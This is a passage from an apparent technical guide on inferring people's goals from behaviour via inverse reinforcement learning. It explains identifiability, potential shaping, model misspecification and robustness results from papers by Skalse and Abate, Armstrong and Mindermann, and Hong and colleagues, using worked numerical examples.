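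Under causal entropy maximisation, the person maximises her discounted reward plus a bonus at each step of α times the entropy of her policy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. Skalse and Abate motivate this with a traveller who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several connections. She may miss a connection, so a plan that tolerates mistakes suits her better.

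One source of ambiguity affects all three models. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward function to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

This change is known as potential shaping. If the person passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

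All the potential terms cancel except the starting state's. Whatever the person does from a state *s*, her total reward changes by −Φ(*s*), so the values of all her actions there shift by the same amount and the best action stays the best. Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so they don't change. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so the policy that maximises reward plus bonus doesn't change either.

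For example, suppose a café has a potential of 1, home has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 whenever the person enters the café, subtracts 0.1 for each further step she stays there, and subtracts 1 when she leaves. If she leaves one step after entering, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. We therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she gets these extra rewards and penalties.

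The other source of ambiguity is chance, because the person chooses an action but not the state that follows. Only the average reward over the possible next states affects her behaviour. If a machine dispenses coffee or tea with equal probability, someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 has the same reason to press the button as someone who values both at 0.5.

Under Boltzmann rationality with a known β, there is no further ambiguity. The choice probabilities reveal how far each action's value falls below that of the best action in the same state. Write this shortfall as *A*(*s*, *a*), which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The expected reward must then be

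*A*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s*′)]

for some function *V* that gives the value of each state. Every choice of *V* produces the same policy, and switching from one *V* to another is a case of potential shaping. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 expected rewards. The policy fixes 30 quantities and leaves the 10 values of *V* free. The same argument works for causal entropy maximisation, with α log π(*a* | *s*) in place of *A*(*s*, *a*), where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of the action.

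| Assumed behaviour | What the policy reveals | Changes to the reward function that it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with every best action visible | Which actions are best in each state | Potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and any change in how much worse the other actions are |
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | How much worse each action is than the best | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
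| Causal entropy maximisation, α known | The log-probability of each action, which fixes the reward up to the choice of *V* | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |

If the analyst doesn't know β or α, she also can't tell a reward function from a positive multiple of it. If she sees only one optimal policy and can't rule out ties, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

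Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity does no harm under any of these models if the analyst uses the learned reward function in the environment where she learned it, but they can't guarantee that the function will work in a new one. For example, a machine that dispenses coffee nine times out of ten would separate the person who likes only coffee from the person who likes both drinks. A different discount factor can also turn harmless shaping into a real incentive. If an assistant planned for the café-goer with the shaped rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, it would count a gain of 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 from every short trip to the café, and might keep sending the café-goer in and out.

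### What a person's mistakes reveal

How often a person makes Boltzmann errors depends on the size of their preference, so these errors can distinguish the impatient person from the lukewarm one without the larger distractor. With an inverse temperature of 5, the impatient person pursues a goal one step away 82% of the time and the lukewarm person 59% of the time.

The amount of noise in people's choices affects how precisely an analyst can estimate their utilities. Suppose an analyst watches 1,000 choices between two options whose utilities differ by 1, and knows the inverse temperature. If the inverse temperature is 0.1, the person picks the better option 52% of the time, and the analyst's estimate of the utility gap has a standard error of about 0.63. If it is 2, the person picks the better option 88% of the time and the standard error is about 0.05. If it is 10, the person probably makes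 no mistakes in 1,000 choices, and the analyst can conclude only that the gap is more than about 0.6.

The information comes from the assumption that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Someone who picks the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the stakes also makes errors, but they give no information about the strength of her preferences. An analyst who wrongly applied the Boltzmann formula to her choices would still get a precise estimate of that strength.

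### Why the planner has to come from somewhere

So far the analyst has known the planner, or at least its general form. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an earlier essay that inferring goals depends on this knowledge. He describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which the analyst has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst must find any reasonable account of what that person wants, and Christiano considers this problem wide open.

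Christiano argues that an assistant that copies a person perfectly will do as well as she does and no better. To do better, it has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. It can't identify them from predictive accuracy, because a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes her mistakes. He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

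Armstrong and Mindermann turn this concern into a theorem. They also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy. They model the person as a reward function and a planner, which specifies what she would do under each possible reward function. They prove that any reward function could have produced the observed policy when paired with some planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. No observation can rule this planner out, because the observer only sees what the person does under the reward function she has.

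This ambiguity is worse than the one caused by potential shaping. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observers can narrow down an optimal agent's reward function by watching it in enough different environments. That doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment. They also apply an earlier result on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

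The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They build three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy but are useless for working out what the person wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the observed policy | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
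| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she actually takes, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she actually takes, 0 for any other | She always does what she wants least |

Given a program for the policy, a few more lines of code produce any of these pairs. Any pair that fits, including the true one, also produces the policy with very little extra code, because the program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. The useless pairs therefore can't be much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

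A similar construction explains the person's behaviour with the opposite reward function. Suppose the true planner *p*, given the true reward function *R*, produces the person's policy. A planner −*p* that flips the sign of any reward function it receives, and then does what *p* would do, produces the same policy when given −*R*. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) is about as simple as the true one, but an assistant that believed it would work against everything the person wants. The planner −*p* generalises the negative inverse temperature in the example of X, Y and Z.

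### What the argument assumes about simplicity

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as flipping a sign or taking a maximum need only short programs. Most people would accept this requirement, although nobody has a general account of which languages are reasonable.

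A more serious gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is noticeably longer than the useless ones. They need this to show that a preference for simplicity picks one of the useless pairs. In the standard version of such a preference, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. If the true pair were the shortest and a useless pair needed ten more bits, the true pair would be about 1,000 times as probable, even though the useless pair was nearly as short.

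The evidence is qualitative. A reasonable account of a person has to include her biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and within one person after she hears an argument. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for dividing behaviour into goals and errors.

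These points show that the true pair is complicated, but so is the policy. If people really do act by pursuing goals with an imperfect planner, the shortest description of their behaviour might include those goals and that planner. The useless pairs would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a reasonable pair also determines how far each decision falls short of what would be best for the person. The useless pairs give trivial answers about this shortfall. If the information can't easily be extracted from the policy, the true pair needs extra length to supply it. That's plausible but unproven, since the shortest program for the policy might happen to include it.

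The argument from reversed rewards still holds despite this objection. Even if the true pair is the shortest, a programmer can often reverse a planner by writing "minimise" instead of "maximise", which need not make the program longer. Simplicity then gives almost no reason to prefer a reward function to its opposite.

The same trick works in physics, where someone could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists every event that will ever happen. Physicists still rely on simplicity with great success, and if two theories make the same predictions about every possible experiment, a physicist can use either. But the choice of pair matters to an assistant that takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it, because two pairs can predict the same behaviour in every situation and still lead the assistant to opposite actions.

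Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise long running times, but the planner that always follows the observed policy runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the planner-reward pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the pairs that maximise or minimise immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses one useless pair in half of the states and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

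### How much the analyst has to assume

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it.

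The assumptions can be weaker than perfect rationality. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, divide the parameters of a behavioural model into those the analyst fixes as a normative standard and those she learns from behaviour. They complain that most work on IRL assumes near-optimal behaviour and learns only a reward function, so it reveals little about how a particular doctor, for example, deviates from the ideal. Their framework can also represent biased beliefs and limits on how much information a person can process.

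Evidence from outside the person's ordinary behaviour can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the only hand that beats hers. These goals are exact opposites in this game, but both lead her to call. If an observer could see that she based her decision on the cards rather than on his manner, that would be evidence that she wants the money. But the observer would need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, which is also a hard problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on behaviour in tasks whose rewards are already known.

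With the impatient and lukewarm people, one modest assumption is enough to get an answer. An analyst who fixes the discount factor at 0.95 will conclude from the original choices that the goal is worth between 0.58 and 0.61. If she fixes it at 0.8, she will get a value between 0.98 and 1.22. Both ranges are narrow, and they differ only because she assumed a different discount factor.

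## Work out what a wrong model would cost

Two analysts who assume different discount factors can't both be right, and every practical model of a person is somewhat wrong, so an analyst needs to know which errors would make her answer unusable. She can find out by supposing that the data came from another plausible process and working out what she would infer from them using her own model.

### What it means for a model to tolerate an error

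*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) turns this idea into a definition. The analyst assumes the behavioural model *f*, but the behaviour comes from *g*. If the true reward function is *R*₂, she sees the policy *g*(*R*₂), and with unlimited data she settles on some *R*₁ for which *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). The paper uses two standards for whether *R*₁ is close enough to *R*₂. The weaker one requires both reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if an assistant can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

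The model *f* is robust to misspecification with *g* if it meets four conditions:

1. If *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), then *R*₁ is close enough to *R*₂. Whatever the person wants, the analyst's answer is good enough even though her model is wrong.
2. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), then *R*₁ is close enough to *R*₂. The analyst would also get a good enough answer if her model were right. Without this requirement, a model that confuses two very different reward functions could pass by luck, because *g* happened never to produce the confusing behaviour.
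3. Every policy that *g* produces is also one that *f* can produce. Otherwise the analyst might see behaviour that her model rules out, as when a noiseless optimal agent is supposed to have waited eight days and worked on the ninth. Her conclusion would then depend on how her algorithm handles impossible data.
4. *f* and *g* differ for at least one reward function. This only stops us from calling a correct model "robust to misspecification" with itself.

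The conditions apply to every reward function that the analyst considers possible, so a single bad case is enough to make a model fail.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with every best action visible | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
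| Boltzmann-rational | Any process that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely | A wrong inverse temperature only |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

The optimality model *f* tolerates no process other than itself. If it did tolerate some other process *g*, an analyst who saw *g*(*R*₂) would infer an *R*₁ with the same optimal policies as *R*₂. But the model predicts the same behaviour for any two reward functions with the same optimal policies, so *g*(*R*₂) would have to equal *f*(*R*₂), which makes *g* the same as *f*.

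The Boltzmann model does better because it can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, and it always treats the most likely action as the best one. If the person's most likely action is her best one, the analyst will learn the right optimal policy, even if the Boltzmann formula gives the wrong probabilities for her mistakes. This guarantee doesn't cover Alice, who put off her nine-day task, because on each of the first eight days she was more likely to wait than to work, although working at once would have been better for her.

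A wrong inverse temperature is harmless if the error is the same in every state, because it only rescales the reward function, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the example of X, Y and Z, a wrong assumption about inverse temperature reversed a ranking because the person had two inverse temperatures, so the error was not the same in every state.

The example also shows that a model can meet the weaker standard and still misrank imperfect policies. The one-temperature model correctly ranks X above Z in the familiar setting and Y above Z in the unfamiliar one, so it preserves the optimal policy. But if an assistant can obtain X or Y and not both, the model ranks these two imperfect policies in the wrong order.

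None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the result on discounting surprising, since analysts often choose a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and have trouble checking it afterwards. They still expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward function. They couldn't confirm this with their definition, under which two reward functions are either equivalent or not.

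### How far apart two reward functions are

To study small errors, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards can be badly misleading. For example, *R* and 100*R* are far apart but rank every policy identically, while 0.001*R* and −0.001*R* are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

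They use the STARC distance instead, which removes differences that can't affect the ranking. For each reward function *R*, they consider all the reward functions that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, and select the one with the smallest sum of squares. They divide this by its length to remove the scale. If *s*(*R*) is the result, the distance is

*d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = ½ ‖*s*(*R*₁) − *s*(*R*₂)‖.

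It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In between, it equals the sine of half the angle between *s*(*R*₁) and *s*(*R*₂), so a distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as close to a right angle, but their formula gives about 0.71 for that.)

The distance also indicates roughly how much a person could lose if an assistant switches to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward function. Her largest possible loss, as a share of the gap between her best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance.

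Suppose the person choosing among X, Y and Z faces either of the two settings with equal probability, whatever she chooses. The distance between her true reward function and the one-temperature estimate is then about 0.31. So an error well below 0.5 is enough to make an assistant buy her the wrong present.

### Small errors with large consequences

A wrong model may still always predict a policy close to the real one. Skalse and Abate prove that such a model is safe only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. They then show that no continuous behavioural model has this property, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can leave the learned reward function at a distance of almost 1 from the true one.

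The simplest example is people who barely care which option they get. With an inverse temperature of 1, someone who values coffee 0.01 more than tea picks coffee 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse them. Their reward functions are at distance 1, even though a person who gets the wrong drink loses only 0.01. This is because the distance compares each loss with the most that the person could gain or lose.

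The theorem still applies if the analyst considers only reward functions of a certain size, because a reward function can be large and contain almost nothing that affects behaviour. This happens when most of it consists of bonuses and penalties that cancel out, like those for entering and leaving the café. To avoid the problem, the analyst would have to assume that the part that does affect behaviour is large.

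### A slightly wrong discount factor

Cancelling rewards also explain why a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose a person travels from home to the office, either directly or via a café, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.94 per step. Take any reward function for her trip, add 0.94*x* for going from home to the café, and subtract *x* for going from the café to the office. These changes are a case of potential shaping. They cancel after discounting, so she behaves the same way whatever *x* is.

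At a discount factor of 0.95 they don't quite cancel. The detour becomes worse by 0.01*x*, so an *x* of 1,000 makes it worse by 10 and an *x* of −1,000 makes it better by 10. With a large enough *x* in each direction, we get two reward functions that lead to identical behaviour in this person but make opposite routes best for anyone who plans with 0.95.

An analyst who assumes 0.95 has to give a single answer for both. If the two reward functions are at distance 1 from each other, any answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in any environment where actions affect what happens next, for any two different discount factors, so there is no guarantee of an error below 0.5. Judging the answer by the person's own discount factor doesn't help, because many reward functions fit equally well at 0.95 and some of them are far apart at 0.94.

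This overturns the expectation in their 2023 paper, but only for the worst case. The example needs bonuses and penalties that are enormous compared with the difference between the routes, and few analysts would consider such a reward function plausible. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such cases might restore a guarantee. For instance, if an analyst knew that only one transition carried any reward, the discount factor would no longer affect which policies were optimal. But the reward functions she leaves in must still include the true one. Some decisions also don't need a guarantee about the whole reward function, since an assistant with the wrong discount factor may still choose good interventions.

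### A slightly wrong view of the world

An analyst can make the same kind of mistake about transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate imagine a walker on a grid who can head up, down, left or right. On slippery ground, a walker who heads right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. On dry ground, the walker always moves in the chosen direction.

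Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight move to the right but 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, heading right is worth 1 under the first and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second, and heading up or down is worth 0 under both, so the walker behaves the same way under either. On dry ground there are no diagonal moves, so heading right is best under the first and heading left is best under the second.

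An analyst who watched the walker on slippery ground but thought it was dry couldn't be sure of learning even which direction the walker preferred. As with discounting, the theorem covers arbitrarily small errors, and a wrong probability for one action in one state is enough. Inference depends on the transition probabilities the person believes, so an analyst who knew the ground perfectly could still go wrong if the walker was mistaken about it.

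### When a better model does give a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a negative result of their own. Their reward function has parameters θ, which the analyst estimates by maximum likelihood. They measure error in the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

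The negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any data set, we can construct a hypothetical person whose policy is as close to the model as we like, for every state and every reward function, but whose true parameters are far from the estimate. The squared error is more than half its largest possible value. The data set isn't a fluke in the usual sense, because each observed action is the person's most likely one.

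The construction adds a sharp spike to the person's action probabilities around each observed action, but only if she has one particular reward function. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more if θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more if θ is near 0. An analyst who sees her pick a number very close to 1 will infer that θ is near 1. But her true θ is near 0, and when θ is below 0.001 she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the number she picked. Because the interval is so narrow, this quirk hardly changes her overall policy.

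Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide with the data. It is also a small-sample problem, because the spikes contain very little of the total probability. A large new sample from the same person would rarely land in them, so the estimate would move towards the truth. The failures that Skalse and Abate describe, however, would remain even with unlimited data.

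The positive result requires both the true policy and the assumed one to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that when we plot the log-probability of any action against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c* > 0. Under this assumption,

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) E<sub>s</sub>[D<sub>KL</sub>(π\* ‖ π̃)].

Here θ̃ is the estimate, θ\* is the true value, π\* is the person's policy and π̃ is the assumed one. The divergence compares the two policies at the true reward function, averaged over the states the person visits. As the divergence shrinks to zero, so does the bound on the reward error. The bound is on the squared error and is linear in the divergence, so an analyst who wants to halve the typical error has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

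For the person choosing among X, Y and Z, the assumed inverse temperature of 1 produces an average divergence of only 0.03. The squared error in the two utility gaps is (1.2 − 0.6)² + (0.5 − 1.0)² = 0.61. If the analyst knows that both gaps lie between 0 and 1.2, and we average the curvature over the two settings, *c* is about 0.09 and the bound on the squared error is about 0.71. The bound is fairly tight, but an error within it still reverses the ranking, so a divergence that looks small may be too large for the decision.

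Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Roughly, it requires that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if θ is from 0 to 4 or from 6 to 10, but not in between. An analyst who sees the person go up has evidence for both a low and a high θ, and a small error in the model could change her estimate from one to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to a catastrophic error that goes unnoticed.

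### What the experiments show

Hong and colleagues also derive bounds on the divergence for particular biases. For a person who discounts by γ\* when the analyst assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|*A*| *R*<sub>max</sub> |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A divergence that large would allow almost any behaviour, so the evidence that small biases do little harm has to come from experiments.

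Hong and colleagues' simplest experiments used three small grids with walls, lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The analyst knew everything except the value of the goal. The simulated person moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and either underestimated this risk or discounted future rewards too steeply. As each bias increased, the divergence and the reward error grew together, and small divergences went with small reward errors. In one grid, even a modest misjudgement of the risk raised both quickly, so the divergence was a better warning sign than the size of the bias.

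They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning to play.

In the last experiment, ten people played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They started with a near-optimal player as the assumed model and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the estimate.

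This is encouraging, but the test was easy. In every experiment the unknown reward was a single number, and the assumed model moved in a straight line towards the human policy. Researchers improving a model usually correct one bias at a time, and may leave in place another bias that the first had been offsetting. The human policy was an imitation of ten people's pooled play, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would infer any one person's goal.

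### The bound needs an identifiable reward

Hong and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate question. They assume fitting the true model to the same data would recover one correct set of parameters, which rules out ambiguity and leaves ordinary sampling error out of the bound.

Strong log-concavity requires an identifiable model. If two different parameter values predicted the same probability for every action, then every action would be more probable halfway between them than at either one, because the log-probabilities bend downwards. That's impossible, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

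This limits the bound's use for choosing a richer model. If the analyst adds separate inverse temperatures for the familiar and unfamiliar settings, her model family contains the true model, so its best member has no model error. But the likelihood then stays the same when a change in an inverse temperature offsets a change in a utility gap, so no positive *c* exists and the bound doesn't apply.

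The guarantee weakens even when the model is only nearly unidentifiable. With a divergence of 0.02, the bound on the squared error is 0.04 if *c* is 1 but 4 if *c* is 0.01. So the lesson that better human models give better rewards applies to changes that make the model more accurate without making the likelihood much flatter.

### Why the two teams sound so different

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
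|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | All of them, unless the analyst can exclude some | A parametric family, with one unknown number in the experiments |
| Measure of reward error | Differences in the ranking of policies | Squared distance between parameters |
| Ambiguity | Part of the problem | Excluded by assumption |
| Positive guarantee | For every possible reward function | On average over data sets |
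| A slightly wrong discount factor | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 | Squared error bounded in proportion to the mistake |

The two results on discounting are compatible. Skalse and Abate's example depends on large cancelling rewards that the analyst can't detect from behaviour. An analyst who knows that only the value of one goal is in doubt has already ruled out such rewards, and changing the discount factor may change her estimate very little.

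Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance between rewards, to the assumption of a unique answer, and to strong log-concavity, which they find opaque. A smaller squared distance doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking. If the analyst doubled both utility gaps to 1.2 and 2.0, the squared error would be 1.36, but she would still rank Y above X. Her actual estimates have a squared error of only 0.61 and get the ranking wrong. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist.

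Skalse and Abate's own argument also has a weakness, because a single contrived reward function is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if the method works for nearly all realistic ones. Their results show that mild misspecification can be disastrous, but not how often it will be. They suggest that future work could examine how likely a large error is, given a probability distribution over reward functions.

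Which analysis is more relevant depends on how the analyst represents rewards. Estimating the value of one known goal is close to the task in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Someone training a large neural network to assign a reward to every situation has ruled out far fewer reward functions, and should take Skalse and Abate's warning more seriously. A parametric family gives only limited protection, though, because an analyst who leaves out something the person cares about has misspecified the reward function as well as the behaviour.

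### When an error is cheap in one direction

How much harm a wrong assumption does can depend on the direction of the error. The analyst in the earlier example assumes that a person chooses equally reliably in both settings. Suppose the person's inverse temperature in the unfamiliar setting is fixed at 0.5, so that Y is worth 1.0 more than Z. If she is *r* times as reliable in the familiar setting, her choices there imply that X is worth 2.4/*r* more than Z.

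The analyst always buys X. If *r* is below 2.4, that's the right choice, so she loses nothing by being wrong about reliability. This includes every case in which the person is more reliable in the unfamiliar setting. If *r* is 3, X is worth only 0.8 more than Z and she loses 0.2 by buying it. If *r* is 4, she loses 0.4. She needs to worry only if the person might be much more reliable in the familiar setting.

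A similar asymmetry arises when a person knows that a robot is watching. A literal person gets on with her task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will help the robot work out what she wants. The robot can interpret either person's actions literally or assume that she is teaching.

A cook is equally likely to be making soup or stew. Soup has to start with chopping onions, but stew can start with either chopping onions or browning meat. A literal cook making stew picks between the two at random, while a pedagogic cook browns the meat to make her plan clear. The robot scores 1 if it brings the right pot, 0 if it brings the wrong one, and 0.8 if it brings both, because the extra pot gets in the way.

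If the cook chops onions, a literal robot assigns soup a probability of two-thirds, so it brings both pots. A pedagogic robot infers that she would have browned meat if she were making stew, so it brings only the soup pot.

| Robot's interpretation | Average score with a literal cook | Average score with a pedagogic cook |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pedagogic | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The literal robot does slightly better than it expected if the cook is teaching, but the pedagogic robot does worst of all if she isn't, because it treats a random choice as a deliberate hint.

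The order of the four scores holds beyond the kitchen example, whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff and each type is a best response to another. The pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so 1.00 can't be less than 0.90. The pedagogic person chooses the best actions for dealing with a literal robot, so 0.90 can't be less than 0.85. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so 0.85 can't be less than 0.75. Literal interpretation therefore has the better worst case.

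It isn't always the better choice, however. In this kitchen, the pedagogic robot scores higher on average if the cook is teaching more than half the time. The theorem also assumes that a pedagogic person teaches the way the robot expects, but a real person trying to be helpful may choose different signals. Experiments with human data support the theorem and suggest that the pedagogic assumption is the more sensitive of the two.

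### Errors that more data can and can't remove

Some errors shrink if the analyst watches for longer. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study this in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, using the example of a friend who plays several slot machines. An observer sees which machines the friend plays but not what they pay, and wants to know how much better the friend thinks one machine is than another.

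In their reference model, the friend plays machine *a* with probability

*q*<sub>a</sub> = *v*((μ<sub>a</sub> − κ)/σ<sub>a</sub>),

where μ<sub>a</sub> is her estimate of the average payout, σ<sub>a</sub> is her uncertainty about it, *v* is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate σ<sub>a</sub> from the number of plays if he knows the friend's initial uncertainty and how variable the payouts are. Reversing *v* then gives μ<sub>a</sub> = κ + σ<sub>a</sub>*v*⁻¹(*q*<sub>a</sub>). The unknown κ disappears when he subtracts one machine's estimate from another's.

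If the friend keeps her probabilities fixed for a batch of plays, the observer can estimate them from how often she plays each machine, with a sampling error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size. Petriconi and colleagues also allow for two kinds of misspecification. The friend may turn her beliefs into choices differently from the reference model, which they call a policy mismatch, or form different beliefs from the same payouts, which they call a gap mismatch.

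A policy mismatch can matter less as the friend becomes surer, because the observer multiplies *v*⁻¹(*q*<sub>a</sub>) by her uncertainty, which shrinks the effect of a given mistake about her probabilities. If her initial uncertainty is 1 and payouts vary by the same amount, her uncertainty about a machine, σ<sub>a</sub>, is 0.5 after three plays of it and 0.1 after 99. In the bound that Petriconi and colleagues prove, the term for a policy mismatch goes to zero over a long record if the friend learns to avoid the worse machines, but the term for a gap mismatch stays the same.

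Part of the improvement comes from the error measure. It averages over all rounds but counts an error only in informative rounds, when the friend plays a machine other than her favourite and both have a reasonable chance of being picked. As she settles on her favourite, these rounds become rare and the average falls automatically. In simulations with four machines and 2,000 plays, the average over all rounds kept falling, but the error in informative rounds levelled off. The error in informative rounds is the relevant one for an observer who needs to know what the friend believed while she was still undecided.

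The friend's learning also limits what anyone can find out about the machines. A good player tries a bad machine only about log *T* times in *T* plays. Petriconi and colleagues cite an earlier result which implies that the error in the bad machine's estimated payout can't fall faster than about 1/√(log *T*). Going from a thousand plays to a million therefore lowers the minimum error by less than a third.

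A model that is wrong about how a person chooses does less harm than one that is wrong about how she learns. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, a player draws a plausible payout for each machine from her beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. This creates no gap mismatch if she starts with the same beliefs as the reference learner and updates them in the same way. A gambler who thinks a machine is due to pay out after a run of losses does create a mismatch. The observer may keep attributing to her the beliefs of someone who learns from losses in the usual way, however long he watches her.

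## Compare simple and flexible models on the data available

The superstitious gambler's plays may still reveal her superstition, because she returns to a machine after losses that would tend to make an ordinary learner leave it. A flexible predictor, such as a neural network or a large table of averages, can pick up this pattern even if nobody thought of it in advance. If it predicts her plays much better than the simple model does, the simple model is missing something. If it predicts no better, either there is little left to find or the flexible predictor has missed it too.

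### How much of the predictable behaviour a model captures

An error rate doesn't show by itself whether a better model exists, because people vary in ways that no model could predict from the information available. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model with two reference points. One is a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and the other is the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. The model's completeness is

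(naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

Suppose the naive rule has an error of 0.20, a simple model has 0.12, and the best flexible predictor has 0.10. The simple model removes 0.08 of the 0.10 that any model could remove, so it is 80% complete. If the flexible predictor had reached 0.04, the same simple model would be only 50% complete.

The analyst can't observe the lowest possible error and has to estimate it. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues do this with a lookup table, which predicts the average answer that other people gave to the same question. They test every model on answers not used to fit it. The table works well if many people answer each question, but it would be useless for a log of clicks in which no situation occurs twice. For that log, the analyst would need a neural network or something similar. If the network falls short of the best possible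 prediction, the simple model will look more complete than it is.

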